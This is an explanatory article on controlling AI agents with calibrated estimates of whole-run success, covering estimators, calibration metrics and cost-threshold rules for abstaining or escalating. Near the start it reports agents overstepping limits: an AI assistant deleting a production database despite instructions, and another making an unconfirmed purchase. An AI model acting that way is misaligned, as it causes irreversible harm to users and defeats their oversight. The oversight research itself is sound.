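# Using calibrated trajectory-level confidence to control AI agents: abstention, asking for help, early stopping and risk budgets

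## Agent runs and the choices a controller has

Trajectory-level confidence is an estimate of the probability that an AI agent will complete a whole task, rather than get a single answer or step right. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, which generates text. The agent works towards a goal by calling software tools, reading the results and using them to choose its next action. A second program, the controller, can monitor the agent and use the estimate to decide whether to let it continue. The estimates are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that about 80% of runs given an estimate of 80% succeed.

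Interest in the subject grew as agents moved from writing text to acting on other people's systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Users can't foresee such a failure from an agent's average success rate, but they might from a probability of success estimated for the individual run.

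### A refund agent

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might be allowed up to 50 steps per customer. Most of its tools only read data, such as looking up a customer by name and postcode or opening an order. A few change the shop's records by filing a return or paying out money. The agent also exchanges messages with the customer between tool calls. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop much like this one, where a language model plays the customer and the agent has written rules to follow. That shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so an agent that returns the wrong item cannot file another return to correct the mistake.

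*LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a case from a successor to that test. A customer has received two tablets, needs only one, and asks for $989.70 back on a Mastercard. The shop's rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and this customer paid with a gift card. The agent has to find the right one of four orders, pick the right tablet, and refuse to send the refund to the Mastercard.

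The full sequence of the agent's actions and the resulting observations is its trajectory, or run. After 12 steps, the controller can see only the first 12 actions and their observations, which are called the prefix. The task outcome, written Y, is 1 if the run reaches its goal and 0 if it does not. Someone has to define that goal. Yao and colleagues compare the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and check that the agent told the customer everything it had to. They note that a run can pass this check even if the agent filed the return without asking for the confirmation that the rules require. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) reviews audits which found that small ambiguities in the rules or the target database can also change the verdict on a run. An estimate of success is therefore always an estimate of whether the run will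 pass a particular check.

The success estimate is the estimated probability that Y = 1 given the prefix h, written P(Y = 1 | h), if the agent continues without intervention. The failure risk is one minus this estimate. The estimate is meaningful even for a single customer, because language models and customers both choose their words partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to different outcomes. If we could restart the same agent from the same prefix 100 times and 70 of the continuations ended well, the right estimate would be 0.7.

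*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives a good reason not to estimate whether the current step is correct. Long tasks have many valid solution paths, so several actions may be correct at the same step, and only the eventual outcome provides a clear label. The refund agent, for example, can open the orders in any sequence, and it can still succeed after opening the wrong one if it notices the mistake.

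### Why a score on the final answer comes too late

Suppose the agent does not notice. At step 4 it opens the wrong order, and at step 9 it quotes the price of an item from that order. The customer, reading quickly, agrees at step 14, and the agent files the return at step 15. The closing message at step 20 follows from the record, so a confidence score computed from that message alone may be high. Even if the score is low, it comes too late to prevent the return.

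*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early, shaky decision, such as choosing the wrong tool, can "poison" the rest of the run and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. The original mistake is then much earlier in the run than the output being scored. Longer runs are also more likely to fail. If each of 50 steps independently had a 99% chance of success and no mistake could be repaired, the whole run would succeed only about 61% of the time.

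Real runs go better than that arithmetic suggests, since agents repair some mistakes and new information can remove doubt as well as add to it. Asking the customer which tablet they mean may raise the success estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, make it one of their main distinctions between agents and question-answering systems that an agent can get missing information before it commits. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast opening a wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may be impossible to undo. For the refund agent, the dangerous step is calling the return or payment tool, so a useful estimate has to be available before that call.

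### The estimator, the policy and the available choices

Controlling an agent requires two separate components, an estimator and a policy. The estimator takes the prefix and outputs the success estimate. The policy is the controller's decision rule, which uses that estimate, perhaps along with other facts about the run, to make a choice. For example, a policy might file the return only if the estimate is at least 0.9 and otherwise ask an employee. The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The same estimator can be used with a stricter policy for large refunds and a looser one for small refunds.

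The controller has six basic choices:

- Continuing costs only the next step's computation and prevents needless interruptions, but it leaves any error already in the run where it is.
- Verifying, for instance by comparing the proposed payment method with the order record, costs an extra tool call or model call and can catch a bad action before it takes effect.
- Routing the next step or the rest of the run to a stronger model costs a higher fee and can prevent failures that come from the first model's lack of skill.
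- Asking the customer or an employee costs their time and attention, plus a wait, and can prevent errors that come from a missing fact or an unclear request.
- Abstaining, which means withholding an answer or an action, costs the benefit of that answer or action and prevents a wrong one from doing harm.
- Stopping ends the whole run, so it costs any remaining chance of success, and it prevents further damage and further spending.

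A controller can combine or vary its choices. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes monitors that check for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions. When a monitor fires, the system may end the run and return the best result so far, pass the task with its current state and error history to a more capable model, or pause the plan and require a different next action.

Any intervention can also be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists cognitive load, time and the economic cost of delay among the burdens of intervening, along with the harm an incorrect intervention can do. For example, if an employee wrongly overrules the refund agent, a run that would have succeeded fails.

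A good estimate of success is not enough to determine the best choice. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two prefixes that both have a failure risk of 0.82, although a handoff to another agent can rescue only one. In the shop, imagine that run A is about to file a return and has an 18% chance of picking the right tablet, while run B has already filed its return and has an 18% chance of having picked the right one. Suppose success is worth 1, a handoff to a stronger model costs 0.1, and the stronger model would get run A right 80% of the time. Continuing either run is worth 0.18. Handing over run A is worth 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, but handing over run B is worth only 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, because a second return can't be filed for the order and so the stronger model can't change the outcome.

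The difference between the two values is the intervention advantage, which is the expected gain from making a given intervention now instead of letting the agent continue. It is +0.52 for run A and −0.10 for run B. A policy whose only input is the number 0.18 has to treat both runs the same way.

### How to measure the quality of an estimate

In an example set of ten refund runs, six succeeded. At step 10, the estimator gave five of the runs a confidence of 0.9, and four of those succeeded. It gave the other five 0.6, and two of those succeeded.

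An estimator is calibrated when the probabilities it states match the observed frequencies. This estimator is overconfident in both groups, since the success rate was 0.8 where it output 0.9 and 0.4 where it output 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each group by its share of the runs, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. With real data the estimates take many values, so the analyst first sorts them into bins, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

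Discrimination is a different property, the ability of a score to rank successful runs above failed ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs, the scores tie in 10, and the failure has the higher score in 2. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

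The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A success with an estimate of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while a failure with the same estimate adds 0.81. The average over the ten runs is 0.225.

The three numbers can change with the estimator. One alternative estimator gives every run a confidence of 0.6, the overall success rate. Another keeps the original two groups but corrects 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4.

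| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| Same value for all (0.6) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Corrected (0.8 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated on these runs but useless for choosing among them, because it gives every run the same confidence. The corrected estimator is also calibrated, but it ranks the runs exactly as it did before the correction. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. As Lin and colleagues note, it equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term for the base rate. For the original estimator, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

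Two further quantities, coverage and selective risk, depend on both the estimator and the threshold. Coverage is the share of runs or actions that the controller lets through, and selective risk is the failure rate among those. If the controller lets through only runs with an original estimate of at least 0.8, coverage is 5/10, or 50%, and selective risk is 1/5, or 20%. With no controller, coverage would be 100% and the risk 40%. Varying the threshold gives a curve of risk against coverage. Lin and colleagues warn that this curve does not account for the consequences of abstaining in the middle of a run, when work may be half-finished.

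A 50-step agent run can yield 50 confidence estimates for a single outcome, which complicates all these measures. Lin and colleagues therefore define trajectory-level calibration separately for each step number, using only the runs that reach that step. If the steps were pooled, overconfidence late in runs could cancel out underconfidence early on.

### From single answers to whole runs

The measures predate AI agents. Glenn Brier published his score for judging probability forecasts in 1950, and in 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, given a fixed penalty for declining. Deep learning renewed interest in both ideas. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration could worsen even as classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling, which simply rescales a network's outputs, was often effective at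 correcting it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv treated a classifier and the rule that decides when to use it as two separate functions. They aimed to choose a rule that makes coverage as high as possible while keeping selective risk below a set target.

All of this work concerned one input and one output, as did most of the research on language models that followed. In that research, people asked a model to state its confidence, calculated it from the probabilities of the words, or sampled several answers and measured how much they agreed. The 120 papers in Lin and colleagues' survey include almost no work on agents before 2024. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the use of confidence changed with the move to agents, from a score attached to a finished output to a signal that steers the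 system while it works. Two methods from this period carry uncertainty forward from step to step. SAUP (2024) gives more weight to steps that matter more in their situation, and UProp (2025) separates the uncertainty of the current decision from the uncertainty carried over from earlier ones.

In January 2026, Zhang, Xiong and Wu named the trajectory-level problem Agentic Confidence Calibration, which means estimating how likely a run is to succeed from the entire process and not only from its final output. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, mainly scores finished runs. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) also scores finished runs, estimating whether a coding agent solved its task. A controller can use such a score to hold back a faulty program before anyone installs it, but the score comes too late to stop a refund that the agent paid out at step 15. To stop the refund,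 the controller needs an estimate based on the steps taken so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* has the agent make this estimate at every step.

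## Estimating the chance that a run will succeed

If an agent reports a confidence for each step, the controller can estimate the run's chance of success by multiplying those confidences. For example, if the refund agent is 95% confident in each of ten steps, the estimate is about 60%. This method needs no training or extra model calls, but the estimate can be far from the true success rate.

### Why the product of step confidences fails

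The product of the step confidences equals the run's chance of success only if one wrong step is enough to ruin the run, every confidence is accurate, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues use the example of a coin to show how far off the product can be when the steps aren't independent, even if every confidence is accurate.

Suppose an agent's run has two steps whose outcomes both depend on the same toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 in each step is still calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

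Only the correlation between the steps has changed. Write p₁ and p₂ for the success rates of the two steps and ρ for the correlation between their outcomes, which lies between −1 and 1. The chance that both succeed is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are 1/2, this comes to 1/4 + ρ/4, which is 1/2 for ρ = 1 and 0 for ρ = −1.

In the shop, a positive correlation is more likely. Suppose the refund agent opens the right order in 80% of runs. It then chooses a permitted refund method 95% of the time if the right order is open, but only 20% of the time if the wrong one is. Overall, it chooses a permitted method in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 80% of runs, and the correlation between success on the two steps is 0.75. Multiplying the two step accuracies gives a 64% chance of getting both steps right, but the actual chance is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.

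The calculation that gave 0.76 is an instance of the chain rule of probability, which holds however the steps depend on each other:

P(every step succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here T is the number of steps and q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The formula is exact, but the q values are hard to estimate. Only runs whose first 49 steps succeeded provide data for q₅₀, and if each q is 0.95, about 81 of every 1,000 runs get that far. Multiplication also works by definition if a step counts as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. As Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can observe that label during a run, and estimating it is the same problem as estimating the success of the whole run.

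They measured the effect of dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. The simulator includes a planning program that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, and they counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. They ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 512 times with a limit of 50 steps. At step 20, the product of the average step accuracies was 0.490, while the actual share of runs with no wrong step so far was 0.622. At step 50, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274. Wrong steps tended to fall in the same runs, so more runs were free of mistakes than independence would predict. The 0.622 is not a task success rate, because an agent can wander for 50 steps without ever moving further from its goal.

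In ALFWorld, one wrong step usually caused a run to fail. The agent recovered in about 60% of the runs with a mistake, but only 10% of those runs succeeded, because recovering had used up too many of the allowed steps.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the product too high. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The model's average confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, but it got only 73–79% of the questions right. Step ECE was 0.16–0.20, depending on the type of question and on whether the model answered all four in one conversation. Multiplying the step confidences gave an ECE of 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. Overconfidence can produce an error this large even when the steps are independent. With a confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of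 0.78 at each of four independent steps, the product is 0.85, while the true chance of success is 0.37.

Only the maths chains answered in one conversation showed measurable dependence, so they can be used to separate the error from overconfidence from the error of ignoring dependence. The product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the actual accuracies was 0.372, and the chains succeeded at a rate of 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.468, and ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.048. Correcting only for dependence would have raised an estimate that was already far too high. Dependence is probably stronger in real agents, since no question in these chains relied on an earlier answer. The confidence error can also lower the estimate, as in ALFWorld, where the agent was underconfident about its individual steps and both errors therefore reduce the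 product.

Lin and colleagues got better results on the chains when they replaced multiplication with logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability. The inputs were simple summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum. ECE for whole chains fell to between 0.04 and 0.18, even though the formula doesn't model how the steps depend on each other. Unlike the product, the regression was fitted to past chains with known outcomes.

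### What the other estimators need

Most other estimators use the whole run. They differ in their inputs, how much compute they need, and how many labelled runs (past runs with known outcomes) they require.

| Estimator | Input | Output | Cost beyond the run itself | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Transcript | Probability | A few words per step, or one model call | None |
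| Combined token probabilities | Probabilities of the words the agent wrote | Score from 0 to 1 | None, if the provider reveals them | None to compute; some to choose the combining rule |
| Agreement between repeated runs | Several runs of the same task | Score from 0 to 1 | Several full runs | None |
| Critical-episode risk | Token probabilities, messages and tool results | Risk score | A comparison of texts at each step | Some, to set the weights |
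| Learned calibrator | Measurements taken from the run | Probability | Almost none | Hundreds |
| Outcome-trained confidence | Transcript | Probability | A few words per step, after training the agent | Every training run |

Learned calibrators and outcome-trained confidence use past outcomes to scale their estimates. The other scores may rank runs well, but a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of success. Stated confidence looks like a probability, but it is often uncalibrated too.

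### Scores that need no training

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared how well scores based on stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated runs predicted whether a finished run had succeeded. It tested the scores on the same agents and tasks, using five language models of widely varying ability. The tasks were 200 multi-turn problems from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of calls to software functions, and the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

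To produce a stated confidence, the model reads the transcript up to its own last action, along with the rules and tool descriptions. It then either states a probability of success or answers "True" or "False" to whether the run succeeded. In the true-or-false version, the estimate is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". On BFCL-v4 this score had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models. On the airline tasks it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, so for some models high confidence went with failure. Calibration also varied widely, with an ECE of 0.05 for one combination of model and domain and 0.56 for another, and it can drift during a single run.

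An estimator can use the probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The geometric mean of these probabilities within a turn gives a confidence score for that turn without penalising long messages. The estimator then has to combine the turn scores into one score for the run. If three of the refund agent's turns score 0.99, 0.60 and 0.97, the mean is 0.85, the minimum is 0.60 and the last value is 0.97. The minimum reflects the agent's hesitation in the middle turn, perhaps over which order to open, but the last value does not. However, the minimum can also cause a false alarm when the agent hesitates between two equally good ways of phrasing a question.

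Bouchard and Chauhan found no combining rule that worked for every model and dataset. For GPT-4o mini, taking the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. Of the 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. These scores take little compute, but a developer needs labelled runs from the same model and domain to find out whether a high score predicts success or failure.

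The third approach is to run the task again and see whether the agent does the same thing. Bouchard and Chauhan made three extra runs per task, with more randomness in the choice of words, and compared each with the original. One of their measures is the overlap between the types of action used. Suppose the original run looked up the customer, opened an order, sent a message and filed a return, while a repeat did the same but transferred the case to an employee instead of filing the return. The runs share three of the five action types that appear in either one, so their agreement is 0.6. Another measure uses a separate language model to compare the two transcripts and judge whether the runs reached the same outcome.

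Judged agreement reached an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, the highest of any score there. It works when runs fail in different ways. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with each other, and the AUROC was only 0.34. Similarly, if a refund agent misreads a rule the same way every time, its runs will agree perfectly even though they are wrong.

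Repeated runs are also hard to use for live control. A shop can't issue a refund three extra times to check whether the agent is consistent, so the repeats have to happen in a simulation with a simulated customer. A live controller could more easily keep the conversation fixed and resample only the agent's next action, but when Bouchard and Chauhan tried this on airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, the AUROC was at most 0.59. Much of the useful disagreement between runs seems to appear only when they have time to diverge.

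Averaged over models and datasets, the AUROC was 0.71 for agreement between actions, 0.69 for self-assessment, 0.69 for judged agreement, 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.60 for agreement between closing messages. These averages use the best score of each kind for each combination of model and dataset, chosen after the outcomes were known. This especially inflates the result for token probabilities, which had at least twelve scores to choose from, while judged agreement had only one. The best single way of combining token probabilities averaged just 0.53 on τ²-bench. The margin of error is typically about ±0.10 for one model on one dataset, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. Self-assessment seems the sensible default, since it needs only one model call and its average is within 0.02 of that for agreement between actions, which needs three more runs.

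### Scoring the worst moments of a run

An average over many turns can hide a short breakdown, such as a stretch where the agent repeats the same failed search. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, built a score that depends mostly on the riskiest steps. It uses four signals:

- Surprisal is the average of −log p over the tokens in a message, where p is each token's probability. It leaves out common function words, numbers and highly predictable tokens.
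- Repetition is the similarity between the agent's current message and the most similar of its recent ones. It is high only if both the meaning and the wording are close.
- Tool mismatch is the distance in meaning between a tool call and the result that comes back.
- The coordination gap is the distance in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

To compare meanings, a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, which adds some computing cost at every step. The risk of a step is the largest of the signals that apply to it, after weighting:

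r = max(U, αD₁, βD₂, γD₃)

U is surprisal, D₁ to D₃ are the other three signals in the order listed, and α, β and γ are adjustable weights. Because the formula takes a maximum, a loop counts in full even when every word in it has low surprisal.

The score for the run is a weighted average of the mean risk of its worst steps and the risk of its single worst step. Suppose eight steps out of ten have a risk of 0.1 and the other two have risks of 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights and the worst 20% of steps, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.825, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.23. All the signals depend only on past steps, so a controller could update the score during the run.

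The result is a risk score, not a probability. Tayebati and colleagues prove that it puts an upper bound on the chance of a breakdown, but the proof assumes that each step's chance of causing one is at most a constant multiple of its risk, and that the steps outside the worst group contribute little. Without a value for that constant, the controller would need labelled runs to convert a score into a failure rate.

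On τ²-bench, Tayebati and colleagues report improving on earlier scores by up to 37.1% in AUROC and by up to 55% in a measure of how accuracy rises as the system rejects its riskiest runs. Bouchard and Chauhan's test of two simplified scores modelled on SAUP, the step-weighting method, suggests some caution about hand-built risk scores. The better one averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on τ²-bench, worse than chance, although it lacked the original method's trained weights.

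TRACER suits runs that fail visibly, because its score rises when the agent loops, when tool results don't fit the tool calls, or when the customer replies unnaturally. None of this happens when the refund agent opens the wrong order, quotes a price from it and files the return. Surprisal might still reflect some doubt about the order, but not about the refund amount, because the formula leaves out numbers.

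### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

With enough labelled runs, a developer doesn't have to guess which signals matter. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from the token probabilities of every step and reduces the run to 48 numbers, or features, in four families:

- 19 features describe dynamics, meaning how confidence changes, such as the average change from one step to the next and the largest drop.
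- 14 describe position, meaning the state of the first and last steps, such as how spread out the probabilities were at the end.
- 10 describe stability, meaning how much confidence fluctuates within a step.
- 5 describe structure, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

The calibrator itself is a logistic regression:

success estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant. w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and the rest of the formula turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses weights that give high estimates to past successes and low estimates to past failures, with a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting noise. The full version penalises the squares of the weights and keeps all 48 features. The reduced version penalises their absolute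 values, which sets many weights to zero. It kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA consist of factual questions, while MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam test reasoning and expert knowledge. GAIA contains assistant tasks that need planning and several tools. They used 500 runs per benchmark, except for GPQA (448) and GAIA (165), and evaluated the calibrator only on runs that were not in its training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled each run by comparing the final answer with the reference answer. Its labels agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases the experts checked, so differences of a few hundredths in ECE may be no larger than the errors in the labels. Every task ends in an answer to a question, and none involves an irreversible action such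 as issuing a refund.

The reduced version did better than stated confidence on each of the three benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give a direct comparison:

| Benchmark | ECE: stated | ECE: calibrator | AUROC: stated | AUROC: calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

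On SimpleQA and GPQA, both calibration and ranking improved. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. AUROC varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.02, so this small gain is uncertain.

The calibrator mainly corrected the general level of the estimates. Its Brier score on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.090, the same score a constant estimate of 0.10 would get if 10% of runs succeeded. Estimates like these can help someone decide whether to use the agent for such questions, but they are much less useful for deciding which of its answers to trust.

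Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, applying temperature scaling to the average token probability of the last step, but ECE on Humanity's Last Exam remained high at 0.436. This is partly because standard temperature scaling can pull a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't correct an overconfident agent that nearly always fails. Logistic regression can, because the constant b moves all the estimates up or down together.

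A calibrator moved to a new benchmark can rank runs about as well as one trained there, even when its confidence is far from the actual success rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.645, about the same as that of a calibrator trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself, but its ECE was 0.504. Both ranking and calibration carried over from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, which are similar benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.732 and an ECE of 0.070. A general calibrator trained on seven benchmarks and tested on GAIA had a lower ECE than one trained on GAIA's own 165 runs (0.118 against 0.142), but also a lower AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

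No single family of features accounts for the results. On a pool of 3,446 runs from the seven benchmarks other than GAIA, all 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843. The five structure features alone, which measure little more than length, gave 0.783. Both figures are probably due partly to differences between benchmarks, since some benchmarks are much harder than others and a run's length helps identify which one it came from. Within individual benchmarks, the AUROC of the reduced version ranged from 0.644 to 0.816.

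Once the labels exist, the method trains in less than a second and produces a new estimate in less than a millisecond. With only 100–400 labelled SimpleQA runs, the logistic regression also had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that took the token probabilities directly as input. To use it during a run, however, a developer would have to train it on prefixes of runs, because many of its most informative features describe the last step, which hasn't happened yet at, say, step 12.

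### Training the agent to predict its own outcome

A calibrator leaves the agent as it is. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* changes the agent, training it to state a confidence at each step that matches how the run will end. The training is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the outcome Y of each attempt serves as the label for every step in it. A step with a stated confidence c earns

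1 − (c − Y)²

The reward for a stated confidence is one minus the step's Brier score, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If the true chance of success is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.7, 0.75 for stating 0.5, and 0.70 for stating 1. The full reward adds a small amount for writing the confidence in the right format and, in most versions, a term that influences how far the confidences spread out. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the average of the attempts at the same task. A simulator provides the labels automatically, but a shop would have to check the outcome of every training conversation.

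The first experiments used recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. The exact reward formula made little difference. Six formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 in WebShop, while training without a reward for calibration gave 0.56.

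*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also reports a simpler baseline, a regression that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. Its AUROCs were 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, which beat the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Step number is informative because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 40 is probably failing. When corrected for step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained model's confidence was close to chance. Training therefore added some information beyond step number and output length, though less than the uncorrected figures suggest.

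Before training, average token uncertainty predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training had the side effect of greatly lowering token uncertainty overall, and the AUROC of the token-based score fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop. Anyone using token probabilities to control an agent would have to check them again after any such training.

In a second set of experiments, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 across the four versions of the reward. Again, much of the drop came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, and only 5.7% of steps came from successful runs, since failed runs are longer. A constant confidence of 0.057 would have had a Brier score of about 0.054.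 The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best was about a fifth better than the constant and the worst was no better.

The first three steps give a fairer test, because step number carries almost no information there. On these steps, AUROC rose with training from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to successful runs, compared with 49% before training. The overall success rate was 20%. The agent performed the tasks about as well as before.

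Most of the gain came from recognising hard tasks. Even at the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Within-task AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates good from bad attempts at the same task, was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. None of the four versions met the criterion set in advance for an improvement on this measure. A refund agent trained this way might learn that requests involving two payment methods tend to go badly, yet be no better at noticing that it has opened the wrong order.

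Results were more encouraging on TextWorld, where live training raised within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. All attempts at a task begin from the same observation, so the gain at the first step must come from differences in the agent's first action. The improvement disappeared over the full run.

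## When a decision needs calibration and when it needs discrimination

Several of these methods brought confidence close to the overall success rate but hardly improved the ranking of runs. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision the controller has to make.

### The cost threshold

Suppose the refund agent is about to file a return. A failed run costs the shop an amount L, and handing the case to an employee, who for now always gets it right, costs c. If the probability of success is p, continuing costs (1 − p)L on average. The controller should continue only if this is no more than c, which means

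p ≥ 1 − c/L

If a failure costs $50 and the employee's time costs $5, the threshold is 0.90.

This is a version of Chow's rule for classifiers, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Lin and colleagues apply it to agents by replacing the classifier's probability for its best answer with the success estimate for the run. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule in which the costs can differ from case to case. If a wrong refund loses the shop the full amount and calling an employee still costs $5, the threshold is 0.75 for a $20 refund and about 0.995 for the $989.70 tablet. For refunds under $5, calling the employee is never worth it.

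The rule works only if the estimate is close to the true probability. Suppose the estimator outputs 0.92 for runs that succeed 80% of the time. The controller lets them continue at an average cost of $10 each, when the employee would have cost $5. If the estimator is underconfident, giving 0.85 when the true probability is 0.97, the shop spends $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1.50. A wrong decision adds an expected cost of L times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, which is $50 × 0.10 = $5 in the first case and $50 × 0.07 = $3.50 in the second.

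An error in a probability estimate changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true probability is 0.93 and the estimate is 0.99, a controller with a threshold below 0.93 continues either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, which depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. A shop with one threshold therefore needs accurate estimates only around that value, but if its thresholds run from 0.75 to 0.995, it needs them across the whole range.

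The Brier score is a reasonable summary of accuracy across thresholds. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average cost per run comes to

L × (Brier score + failure rate) / 2

The failure rate here is for the agent working alone, so it is the same for every estimator, and a lower Brier score means smaller losses from decisions on average. A team that mostly uses high thresholds can give them more weight. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) builds a family of such scores for whole runs. Each compares the estimate at every step with the final outcome and takes a weighted sum of the results. By default, the weights fall steadily, so the first step of a 50-step run counts 50 times as much as the last. An estimator gets the best expected score only if it outputs the true probability at every step.

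Estimation errors can also differ between types of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Similarly, a shop whose estimator is overconfident only about exchanges could require a confidence of 0.95 for exchanges and 0.90 for refunds. The shop would need past runs with known outcomes to choose those thresholds, just as it would to correct the estimates.

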